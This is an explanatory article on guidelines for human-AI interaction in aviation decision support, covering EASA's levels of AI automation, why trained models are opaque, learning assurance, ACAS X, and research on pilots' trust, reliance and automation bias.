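# Guidelines for human-AI interaction in aviation decision support: opaque models, trust and reliance

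## Decision support tools in cockpits and control rooms

A decision support tool gathers, interprets or ranks information for a person who makes the decision. In aviation that person is usually a pilot or an air traffic controller, and the decision may be where to land, which of two converging aircraft to turn, or how to route a flight around a storm. Cockpits and control rooms have had such tools for decades. Some of the newer ones contain artificial intelligence (AI), often a model trained on data rather than programmed rule by rule, and users mostly cannot follow how the model arrived at its advice.

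Guidelines for human-AI interaction are recommendations on how to design decision support tools for their users, such as what to put on the screen, how much to explain and when to warn. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and equipment in Europe, writes some of these guidelines. They are binding only when a rule or an approval requires compliance. Whether they are worth the effort depends on what the tools do, how people use them, and whether design affects that use.

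### Supporting a decision and automating it

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered engineers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may automate one heavily and leave another manual.

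An autopilot carries out all four steps for a narrow task. The crew enters a target, such as a heading and an altitude of 35,000 feet, and the autopilot repeatedly reads the sensors, calculates the error, chooses a correction and moves the control surfaces. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. An autopilot fits this definition, but a decision support tool fits it only in part. The tool may take over collecting weather reports, but it leaves the action to a person and, at least in principle, the choice as well.

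In practice, the line between supporting a decision and making it is blurred. A tool can list every airport within range, remove the unsuitable ones, or recommend just one. The captain decides in all of these cases, but a captain given a single recommendation has much less left to do and may simply accept it under time pressure. Parasuraman and colleagues make the wider point in their abstract that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A pilot given a ranked list no longer collects the weather for each airport but has to check the ranking, and the mistakes a person can make in checking are quite different from those in collecting the weather.

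### Two established tools

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the best-known decision aid in airliners. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how soon and how closely they will pass. If another aircraft becomes a threat, the crew first hears a traffic advisory pointing it out. About 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

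TCAS collects and analyses data on nearby traffic and chooses a manoeuvre, which the pilot flies. The pilot has little freedom to disagree, because under international procedures crews follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. On some Airbus types the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the crew supervises.

The conflict probe, a tool for air traffic controllers, combines flight plans, radar tracks and wind forecasts to project the path of every aircraft up to about 20 minutes ahead. It marks pairs predicted to pass too close to each other, which en route commonly means less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically. A basic probe provides only this analysis, so the controller still has to work out which aircraft to turn and by how much. Some versions let the controller test a turn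 on the screen before giving the instruction.

Both devices, in their conventional form, follow rules that engineers wrote. An AI-based diversion adviser has a broader task, because choosing an airport involves trade-offs that no single formula obviously settles.

### A diversion with three candidate airports

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. Suppose an Airbus A320 in cruise loses one of its three hydraulic systems. It flies more or less normally but will need a longer runway to stop, and the destination is 90 minutes away. Airport A is 15 minutes away and has a short, wet runway. Airport B is 25 minutes away and has a long runway with a gusting crosswind. Airport C is 40 minutes away and has a long runway, light wind and the airline's mechanics, but fog is forecast there within the hour.

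Crews can work through such a problem with FORDEC, a method that *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) dates to the 1990s. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and someone has to keep flying the aircraft throughout these steps. The facts are what failed, what else stopped working with it, how much fuel remains and how much runway the aircraft now needs. The options are to land at A, B or C, or to circle while the crew learns more. The pilots then compare risks and benefits. A gets everyone on the ground soonest but leaves little margin for stopping. B has runway to spare but a crosswind perhaps near the limit. C is the best choice now but may be the worst in 40 minutes. The captain decides, and the crew carries out the decision by changing the route, running checklists,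 calling the controller and informing the cabin. The crew then checks the decision against events, and starts again from the facts if the fog arrives early.

*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA review by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), opens with two real cases. In one, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst during the climb out of Singapore in November 2010, and the debris damaged the hydraulics, electrics, brakes, flight controls and fuel system. The crew spent more than 90 minutes working through alerts on the aircraft's central monitoring display. The display often showed instructions to repeat actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The pilots could plan their successful landing only after they set the list of alerts aside and asked what still worked.

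In September 2007, as American Airlines Flight 1400, an MD-82, was leaving St. Louis, a cockpit light indicated that a starter valve was open. The pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not open the relevant checklist. The engine fire warning moments later seemed to surprise the first officer. Investigators attributed the failures that followed partly to delay in completing the fire checklist, which the crew had interrupted several times for other tasks.

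One crew had far too many instructions, and the other had a light with no explanation of its consequences. In terms of the four stages, the equipment on both aircraft acquired information well but was poor at analysing what it meant for that particular flight. Mosier and colleagues attributed the Qantas problem to display logic that could not take the context into account. The reviewers picked these two accidents to make a point, so the accidents are weak evidence of how often such a gap matters, but they do show where a tool could help.

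### How IPAS rates an airport

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is building a research system, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), to fill that gap. Its designers started by interviewing seven active airline pilots. According to Ternus, who wrote her thesis on the system, the pilots wanted better forecasts of weather and traffic along the route, and a system that would interpret technical faults and assess their operational impact. They also required that crews know which criteria the AI uses to evaluate options and how recent its data are, and that crews train with it regularly. Seven pilots are a small sample, but their request for help with technical faults fits the two accidents fairly well.

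IPAS has three main parts. A data collector gathers the aircraft's status and performance from onboard systems and adds outside data, such as weather, traffic and infrastructure. An AI core module uses these data to assess the situation, project how it will develop and generate options. A crew interface presents the results as graphics and processes the pilots' input.

In the A320 example, the sequence would go roughly as follows. The system recognises the hydraulic fault and first displays how it affects the flight and what an airport must now offer, such as a certain length of runway. The crew then moves to a list of airports, each with an overall IPAS rating and coloured icons for six "factor groups": distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. Airport A would presumably rate poorly on runway and B on wind. The assessment of C depends heavily on whether the visibility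 icon reflects the weather now or on arrival, which is why the pilots' demand for fresh data matters. Selecting an airport opens a page that lists each factor with its value and a colour for its rating.

That covers most of the facts, options, and risks and benefits steps of FORDEC. The crew still makes the decision and handles the steps that follow. A pilot can check the listed runway length against a chart but may not be able to retrace how dozens of values became one overall rating.

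DLR designed the IPAS adviser for emergencies, and Ternus extended it to ordinary flights by adding a function that monitors the route and destination and sends updates and recommendations. One reason was commercial, since airlines may not pay for something they hardly ever use. Another was trust, because a crew that first uses IPAS in an emergency has no experience of when it is right, and daily use might give them that experience. Ternus tested the extended version with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator and varied the amount of explanation.

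### EASA's four levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how they relate to the end user, the pilot or controller who receives the output during operations. The names below come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific in September. The last column places the tools by what they do.

| Level | EASA's name | Part played by the AI | Tools at this level, by function |
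|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Acquires and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | None of the three |
| 1 | AI augmentation and assistance | Supports the user in acquiring information, analysing it or deciding | Conflict probe; TCAS with the pilot flying the advisory; IPAS |
| 2 | Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | TCAS with the autopilot flying the advisory |
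| 3 | Advanced automation | Operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | None of the three |

When EASA (2026) released the latest draft of its guidance in June, it explained that the end user at level 3 may be at a remote location or absent. Strictly speaking, the levels apply only to AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a lay summary of the draft's opening chapters, notes that EASA distinguishes AI from traditional programs with hand-written rules. The table includes TCAS and the ordinary conflict probe to show which level an AI system with the same job would be assigned.

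Level 1 is broad enough to include both a display that only points out another aircraft and an adviser that names one airport for a damaged A320, although the adviser has far more influence on what a crew does next. The same summary describes a split into 1A, for tools that improve a person's perception, and 1B, for tools that help the person choose. On that reading, a conflict probe belongs in 1A, and TCAS and IPAS belong in 1B.

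### What is in use in late 2026

TCAS and conflict probes are everyday equipment. AI already supports many commercial aviation operations, but safety-critical roles are still to come, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, July 2026).

The product nearest to approval seems to be a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that uses machine learning to detect other aircraft. It is called PilotEye in aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista in helicopters. Both versions would belong at level 1 because they help a pilot notice traffic. Daedalean was already working with the avionics maker Avidyne on American approval for PilotEye in 2021 (AIN, 2025). By June 2025, delegations from the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and AIN (2025) reported that certification was expected at the end of that year. The systems are to meet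 design assurance level C, the middle of a five-step scale from A, the strictest, to E.

The expected certification date slipped, and in October 2025 AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said a traffic detection system would "potentially" be certified early in 2026. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named runway overrun warnings as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. As of early October 2026, no approval of Daedalean's system appears to have been made public. Aerospace Testing International reported that Destinus has bought Daedalean and wants its technology for uses including interceptors and cruise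 missiles, and that the civil work is to continue.

Tools that advise on a choice are at an earlier stage of development. IPAS, for example, runs in simulators. EASA held a contest for industry projects, the "AI Olympics", at its AI Days in Cologne on 9 and 10 September (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported ten finalists out of 50 submissions. One was FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, which is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says that crews can trace the tool's reasoning and that the pilot "remains the decision-maker". These are the maker's own claims, and the medals depended on an audience vote, so neither is evidence of how crews would perform with the tool. Two other finalists, one for analysing safety reports and one for certification engineers, are for use on the ground.

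Rohde & Schwarz demonstrated CERTIUM AI, a tool for air traffic controllers, at a trade show in Lisbon in May 2026. According to ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä* (2026), it transcribes radio calls, passes clearances to the control system and flags instructions that pilots read back incorrectly. A demonstration does not establish that the tool is ready for routine use in a control room.

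Most of these products can therefore still change. The rules are still in preparation, but EASA has already applied its first two guidance papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it sets for a novel design.

### The argument for guidelines

EASA warned in its September paper that operators may over-trust or under-trust an AI system's output, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The argument for guidelines has four steps and depends on all of them. For instance, if design has no effect on how people use advice, a guideline will achieve nothing even if every manufacturer follows it.

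1. End users cannot see how the advice of an AI tool arose. The A320 crew can read that Airport C is at the top of the list, and perhaps which values went in, without being able to retrace the ranking.
2. Users rely on such advice too much or too little. They fly to C because the tool ranks it first, although the fog is already forming, or they reject C when it really is the best choice. Opacity may be one cause of this among several, since people can also misjudge a tool whose rules they know.
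3. The design of the tool can change that. Reasons, a stated confidence, a warning about operating limits or a different division of the work would have to make crews better at telling good advice from bad. Making them like the tool more would not count.
4. Guidelines bring such design into products. For that, manufacturers must follow them of their own accord, or a regulator must insist.

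## What makes a model opaque, and to whom

The first step of the argument concerns whether end users can see how a tool's advice arose, which depends on both the tool and the user. A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. The same model may therefore be opaque to a captain but not to the engineer who built it. Time matters too, since a captain who could follow the model given a free afternoon may be unable to with four minutes to the next turn.

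The words "even with full access" exclude secrecy as a form of opacity. If a manufacturer keeps a four-line ranking formula as a trade secret, crews cannot follow the ranking, but they could if the formula were published. Publishing every number inside a large neural network would still not let crews follow its output. Unfamiliarity also differs from opacity, though the two can feel much the same in the cockpit. A puzzling display that becomes clear after a day of training was only unfamiliar.

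A neural network can be hard to follow even if it always gives the same output for the same input. People sometimes attribute the difficulty to randomness, which does play a part in training most networks, for instance in their starting values. But EASA's March 2024 concept paper, its guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2, covers only models that the developer freezes before approval, and a frozen network is normally consistent in this way.

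Opacity is also separate from reliability. A network that nobody can understand may pick the right airport 99 times in 100, while the easily understood rule "always land at the nearest airport" would put the damaged A320 on the short, wet runway at Airport A.

### Two diversion advisers

Imagine an adviser that scores each airport from 0 to 10 on runway, weather and distance, multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds up the results. With invented scores for the A320's three candidates, the screen might show this:

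| Airport | Runway (weight 0.5) | Weather (weight 0.3) | Distance (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4.9 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 7 | 7.1 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.7 |

A pilot can recompute the totals and, more usefully, see what they depend on. C leads B by 0.6, so B moves ahead if C's weather score falls below 6. A captain who thinks the fog forecast makes C's weather score of 8 too high can therefore judge whether lowering it would change the ranking.

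The formula is flawed because a very close airport with perfect weather and an unusable runway would score 5.0 and rank above Airport A. But anyone who reads the formula can find this flaw before a crew encounters it in flight.

A neural network trained on past diversions could replace the formula. It might take 40 values for each airport, pass them through two layers of 100 units and produce one score. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function, such as turning negative totals into zero. Such a network has 14,301 weights and constants. Training starts them at more or less random values, runs the recorded cases through the network, and repeatedly adjusts them so that the scores better match the crews' choices.

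An engineer could recompute Airport C's score by hand from all 14,301 numbers in the network and still not know how much the fog had affected it. The formula gives weather a fixed weight of 0.3, but in the network the effect of visibility passes through 100 units in the first layer alone, and what each unit contributes depends on the other 39 values. Following the path therefore has to mean being able to tell which facts drove the result and what would have changed it.

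The training data add another problem, because they record where crews went, which is not always where they should have gone. If this airline's crews mostly diverted to airports with company mechanics, the network may favour C for its mechanics, even when the fault calls for landing as soon as possible. Nobody wrote that preference down, and nobody could find it by reading the weights, but an engineer might find it by changing one input at a time, which is the basis of some methods of explanation. Deep networks also extract their own features from the data, and developers cannot tell which of those features matter most for learning the task, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a DLR preprint by Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025).

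This is not true of everything that learns from data. If a learning algorithm set the three weights in the table, a pilot could still recompute the totals. EASA notes that simpler models are usually easier to explain and may cope better with new data, and it lets developers choose one if it performs well enough. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), some applicants are moving towards knowledge-based AI, which draws its conclusions from explicit facts and rules, because of aviation's safety standards. So opacity is partly the designer's choice, and a designer may accept it to get better performance.

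### Who needs to see what

Suppose the crew follows the network's advice to fly to C, the fog arrives early, and the aircraft lands at another airport with very little fuel left. Several people now want to know why the tool ranked C first, and they want different kinds of explanation.

The developer wants to find and repair the fault, which might be that the network scores airports too highly when fog is forecast but has not yet formed. To discover that, the developer has to connect inputs with outputs and find where the model performs poorly. The certifier, who works for an authority such as EASA, has to judge whether the developer looked in the right places and whether the remaining errors are tolerable. Both need a lot of technical detail and have months to study it.

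An accident investigator works backwards from one event. EASA wants the system's data recorded from when it starts operating, in crash-resistant memory if the system is on board. The data should allow an investigator to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and the exchanges with the crew. If the visibility report for C was 50 minutes old, the recording would show it. If all the inputs were correct and the network still put C first, the investigator would know what happened but not why the network chose C.

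The pilot needs the least detail but needs it soonest. The captain has to anticipate what the tool will do and understand this recommendation before B is out of reach. "C leads on runway and present weather; forecast issued 50 minutes ago" might be enough. A picture of which internal units responded to the visibility value might interest the developer but would not help the captain.

EASA separates operational explainability, for end users, from development and post-operational explainability, for engineers, authorities and investigators. EASA defines an explainable tool as one that gives information with the right detail and at the right time, so whether a tool meets the definition depends on the audience. For example, a short reason on the screen may satisfy the captain while the developer does not know whether it is true.

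### Why a trained network breaks the chain of requirements

Pilots have never had to read the software they depend on, because other people check it systematically. Guidance such as DO-178, the main standard for airborne software, bases this check on requirements. For example, one requirement might be that the adviser must never rank an airport first if its runway is shorter than the landing distance the aircraft needs. Engineers break this down into more detailed requirements, programmers write code for each, and testers try cases on both sides of the limit, such as a runway one metre too short. Records link every step in both directions, so a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code, or a line of code to the requirement it serves. A line that serves no requirement has to be removed or justified. Testers also measure which parts of the code their tests have run, because code that no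 test has run may reflect a forgotten requirement or contain a function nobody asked for.

With a trained network, the problem starts with the requirements. Engineers can write down the runway requirement, but not everything that makes one airport better than another, which is largely why they turned to training. The training examples replace the missing requirements. An error in those examples, or a type of failure that rarely appears in them, therefore acts like an error in the specification, but reviewers have no written requirement to correct.

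A reviewer cannot trace the runway requirement to a particular weight in the network, or say what any one weight is for, because every weight takes part in many outputs. Measuring which code the tests have run does not help much either, since almost any input makes the program carry out the same multiplications and additions. A single test can therefore run nearly every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network ranks airports in fog.

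Engineers can still test the requirement by giving the network thousands of airports with short runways and counting how often it ranks one first. They can also put an ordinary, traceable filter after the network to remove those airports from the list. But they can no longer use the design to explain why the network should also handle untested cases correctly.

Werner and colleagues attribute the shortcomings of DO-178 and related standards to this change from requirements-driven to data-driven development. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says more cautiously that the behaviour of such systems "may be difficult to describe fully" by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

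### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

EASA replaces the broken links with learning assurance. This is planned evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements, performs well on data it has not seen and withstands disturbances. The requirements for the whole system stay in place, and EASA sets out a "W-shaped" process below them. Developers specify the data, collect and check them, train the model and test it, then install it in the software and hardware that will run it and test it again. They keep separate data sets for training, for comparing versions during training, and for the final test. Some of the requirements that emerge during this process do not derive from a higher-level requirement, and EASA asks developers to pass these to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

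Much of the evidence is about data. To check whether a data set is complete, developers can divide each operating condition into bands and count the examples in every combination. This method is sensible, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with five bands each give almost 9.8 million combinations, so 100,000 recorded cases would leave about 99% of them empty. Many of the empty combinations are impossible or irrelevant, but someone has to decide which. EASA acknowledges that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert work and judgement.

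Developers must also show how far performance in service could fall short of performance in development. EASA's guidance includes a classic formula for this gap:

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and d measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. For the weighted sum that chooses between two airports, d is 3. With 100,000 examples and δ at 1%, its error rate in service should exceed its error rate in training by no more than about 2 percentage points. For a network with a d of 50,000, the same formula allows a gap of 83 points, which is too wide to guarantee much even if the network performs very well. EASA acknowledges that the values for large networks are often too big to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. Developers who have a large separate test set can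 use it to get a better figure.

All these guarantees depend on the cases in service resembling the cases in the data, so developers need an operational design domain, the conditions under which an AI system was designed and shown to work. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions that apply to the whole system, and "operational design domain" for the refined conditions that apply to the component containing the model. For a diversion adviser, the operational domain might include certain aircraft types, regions and kinds of failure. The operational design domain would add details that matter to the model, such as the age of weather reports and how often each combination of conditions occurs.

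Werner and colleagues defined an operational domain for PYCASX, a research system for avoiding collisions. It covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and aircraft that broadcast their position, and it excludes adverse weather. For the design domain, they propose adding two columns to the table, one for the statistical distribution of each value and one for the sensor that supplies it. Their method assumes that anything missing from the table has no effect on the system, which developers must check later. This assumption could be the weak point for a diversion adviser. If nobody lists night closures, the adviser may be tested thoroughly and still recommend a closed airport. A monitor that warns when conditions leave the domain would not catch the omission, because it can check only the listed conditions.

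Learning assurance can show that a model works well within stated limits without explaining why it made any one recommendation. EASA acknowledges that its process may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, especially for neural networks, and plans for the risk that remains when the design stays opaque. For now, EASA will not accept machine-learned components at design assurance levels A and B, so the highest available is level C, the target for Daedalean's traffic detector.

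### ACAS X and the table with no reasons in it

ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that includes the designated successor to TCAS, makes a good test of the definition because its core does not have to be a neural network. Its advice comes from tables that engineers compute in advance. Roughly, they divide possible encounters into a grid of situations, described by such things as the height difference, the climb rates and the time left. They assign a very high cost to a collision, a small one to alerting the crew and another to reversing an earlier instruction. A statistical model supplies the chances of what the aircraft will do next. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates, for every situation and every possible advisory:

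cost of an advisory = its immediate cost + the average, over the situations that may follow, of the lowest cost available there

In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

Anyone with the file can inspect any entry. If an entry gives "climb" a cost of 0.012 and "descend" a cost of 0.015, the system will advise a climb. But each number sums up a huge number of branching futures, and the entry contains only the total, so even full access to the table doesn't explain why climbing has the lower cost. By the definition above, the table is therefore opaque to the pilot, and to an engineer who has only the table.

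The table is less opaque to the engineers who computed it, because they chose the penalties and the model of aircraft movement and wrote both down. They can raise the penalty for a reversal, run the calculation again and see whether the advice changes. They can also justify the whole table as the policy with the lowest total penalty under stated assumptions, which they can debate. The only comparable statement for the diversion network is that its output should resemble past choices. Opacity therefore comes in degrees, and a model can be opaque without having been learned from data.

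The label "AI" is also not a very good guide to whether a system is opaque. EASA's roadmap counts search and optimisation methods as AI, which might well include ACAS X, along with expert systems whose rules are readable. EASA's 2024 concept paper covered only machine learning, but its June 2026 draft also covers knowledge-based AI.

The ACAS X tables are too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory, but Werner and colleagues note that this loses some information. PYCASX combines the networks with small lookup tables to preserve the original values exactly. Its network is no more readable than any other, but in one respect it is much easier to trust than the diversion network. Developers can check every entry against the correct answer in the original table, whereas there is no table of correct answers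 for the best airport after a hydraulic failure.

### Pilots never understood the old avionics either

The most serious objection to the first step is that opacity is not new to pilots. They do not see the code of their avionics, and few could read it. The flight management system, the computer that stores the route and calculates speeds and descents, has puzzled crews since the 1980s, and "what's it doing now?" is an old cockpit joke. On early A320s, one knob set either an angle of descent or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The display read -3.3 for an angle of 3.3 degrees and -33 for 3,300 feet per minute, which on approach is about four times as steep. After an Air Inter A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, investigators considered confusion between the two modes a plausible cause. The unhelpful alerts on the Qantas A380 also came from conventional logic. Crews have used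 such equipment for 40 years, so it is fair to ask why a neural network should need anything more.

A model's opacity depends partly on whether anyone can explain its behavior after it surprises someone. An engineer could identify the rule behind the A320's knob, an instructor could teach it, and Airbus could change the display, as it later did. Nobody can write a similar explanation in the diversion network's manual, because nobody knows the rule it follows, and there may be no rule short enough to print.

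A network's mistakes are also harder to predict. Conventional software often fails in situations its developers overlooked, and an experienced engineer can guess some of them. A network may fail on a case that looks ordinary to a pilot but differs from the training data in a way nobody noticed. EASA asks developers to look for such failures, including by testing the model with inputs designed to mislead it. Fixing a network is also riskier. Retraining it to handle fog correctly can change all 14,301 numbers, and therefore how it ranks airports that have no fog. Changing a few lines of traced code can have side effects too, but engineers can follow the links to see where to look.

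A modern airliner runs so much software that no single person understands all of it. Traceability proves only that each part of the software has a purpose, which does little to help a crew when the parts combine in a confusing way.

Most of the objection still holds for the pilot in flight. Its first step is true of the diversion network, but it is also true of much equipment with no AI in it, and it is false of the weighted sum. A guideline requiring tools to show the reasons for their output could help users of a flight management system just as much. But the objection's conclusion that nothing has changed is wrong. Pilots could always rely on someone else to read how a tool worked, but nobody can do that for a large neural network, and others can supply only test results.

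## Trust, reliance and following wrong advice

If nobody can tell how a diversion adviser ranked its airports, the crew can either accept the ranking because the adviser did well in tests or check it against other evidence. The second step in the argument for guidelines is that users often rely on the advice too much or too little. Among professional pilots, researchers have documented overreliance more often than underreliance, as Mosier and colleagues noted in their 2017 review for NASA. This may be partly because a crew that ignores good advice and still lands safely has little to report.

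### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Madsen and Gregor (2000) also include a willingness to act on what a decision aid recommends. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output or leaving a task to it. Trust and reliance quite often don't go together, and it is easier to examine whether they do when the definition of trust leaves out the willingness to act.

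How much pilots rely on a system can differ from how much they trust it. Suppose the A320 captain distrusts the diversion adviser because it gave poor advice last month. Now a second hydraulic system is losing pressure and there is no time to compare airports, so the captain relies on the adviser anyway and flies to the airport at the top of its list. On a quieter flight, a first officer who trusts the same adviser still reads the weather reports for all three airports because the airline's procedures require it. Rules also lead crews to follow a TCAS resolution advisory whether or not they trust the system.

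Lee and See distinguished three bases of trust in automation, which Mosier and colleagues summarise as performance (how well it does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An opaque model largely removes process as a basis. A crew can infer little from a tool's purpose about whether a particular recommendation is right, so trust has to rest mostly on performance, and a crew that diverts once every few years sees very little of that. Trust also varies with factors unrelated to the tool. Hoff and Bashir, in a review of research from 2002 to 2013 that Mosier and colleagues describe, list personality, age, culture, mood and workload among these factors.

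Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate their trust or estimate how often the tool is right. They measure reliance by counting how often people act on the output. This count can overstate reliance, because a captain who would have chosen the same option anyway agrees with the adviser without relying on it. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) avoided this problem by having participants record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation and making a final decision. Any change of mind shows the influence of the advice. But committing to an answer first can also make people think harder, so the method may reduce the over-reliance it is meant to detect.

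### An adviser that is right 90 times in 100

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. How much harm it does also depends on whether the crew follows right advice. Suppose an adviser recommends the right airport in 90 of 100 cases. For simplicity, assume that a crew overriding wrong advice always finds a good airport, and a crew overriding right advice always ends up with a bad one.

| Crew | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
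|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Overrides rarely | 88 | 8 | 90 |
| Overrides selectively | 86 | 4 | 92 |
| Overrides one case in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 82 |

The crew that rarely overrides catches two of the tool's mistakes and adds two of its own, so it does no better than the tool alone. The selective crew catches six mistakes and adds four. It follows the tool in 90 cases out of 100, exactly as often as the tool is right. The crew that overrides at random also follows the tool in 90 cases, but it makes ten more wrong decisions than the selective crew. Matching the overall amount of reliance to the tool's reliability is therefore not enough, because the crew also has to be able to tell which ten recommendations are wrong.

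If the tool is right with probability p, and the crew follows a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice, then under the same assumption:

share of correct decisions = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

The formula implies that when a tool is very accurate, a selective crew can make fewer correct decisions than it would by following all the advice. If the adviser is right 99 times in 100, and the selective crew still catches 60% of the wrong advice and rejects about 4% of the right advice, the crew makes about 95 correct decisions in 100, four fewer than if it had followed everything. This happens because the crew has hardly any wrong advice left to catch and more right advice to reject by mistake.

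The assumption is crude because, with three airports to choose from, a crew that rejects a wrong recommendation may pick a worse airport, and a crew that rejects the best airport may still land safely at the second best. The count also treats all mistakes as equal, although running off the end of a short runway is much more serious than flying 20 minutes longer than necessary.

In the Munich dissertation *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) judges reliance by outcomes because this is easy to measure, but concedes Fok and Weld's objection that relying on a tool that is nearly always right can be sensible even when the tool is wrong. Fok and Weld would ask instead whether the tool could be expected to do better than the person on that decision. By this standard, a crew that would pick the right airport only 80 times in 100 unaided acts sensibly in following the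 90% adviser, unless available evidence shows that this recommendation is a bad one. Experimenters can often put such evidence on the screen, which makes their results easier to interpret than most accidents.

### The false engine fire

People who rely on a tool can make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the tool did not point it out. A commission error is following a wrong instruction or recommendation from the tool. If the adviser monitors the weather at Airport C and fails to report fog, a crew that has stopped reading the weather reports makes an omission error. If the adviser ranks Airport C first and the crew goes there despite a fog forecast on the next screen, the crew makes a commission error.

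In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied both kinds with pilots of "glass cockpits", which have electronic displays in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which automated systems missed events or gave false indications. In one event, the alerting system displayed an engine fire warning that no other cockpit indicator supported. Every pilot shut down the engine, although it was working.

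A pilot who doubts a fire warning has a good reason to obey it anyway, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while an engine fire that the crew ignores may destroy it. If the pilots had noticed that the other indicators were normal and shut down the engine to be safe, the result would be weak evidence of bias. But their memories suggest that this is not what happened, since many later "remembered" supporting signs of fire that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. In a follow-up study in 2001, as Mosier and colleagues describe it, the two crews that left the engine running correctly reported that no other indicator had shown a fire.

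Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed such errors to automation bias, which they defined as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term more loosely for over-reliance on automated systems in general. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates a poor process from a bad result. For example, if a crew carefully checks the adviser's choice against a weather forecast but lands in fog because the forecast was also wrong, it has followed wrong advice without showing automation bias.

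### What an imperfect aid gains and costs

The fire study could not show how the same people would have done without the automation. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, made that comparison in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a late-1990s report to NASA. She gave 80 students flying tasks on a desktop computer. They had to track a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

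The session contained 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction for 88 of them, a wrong instruction for six and no message for six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The averages are below. The last figure, for unaided students on the events where the aid's instruction was wrong, was calculated from the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
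|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped the students on about 11 events and hurt them on about six, so they did better with it than without it. But they would have scored 88 by obeying every message without looking at a gauge, and with the gauges in view they scored less than one point higher. They corrected some of the aid's mistakes but lost nearly as much by failing to act on correct messages. The crew that rarely overrides in the diversion example is in almost exactly the same position.

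Most of the students made several commission errors. Only one student with the aid rejected all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. When Skitka asked them afterwards how reliable the aid was, they estimated about 82%, although 94% of its instructions had been correct. Judged by these estimates, they trusted the aid too little, but they still relied on it too much when it was wrong, which a trust questionnaire would not have revealed.

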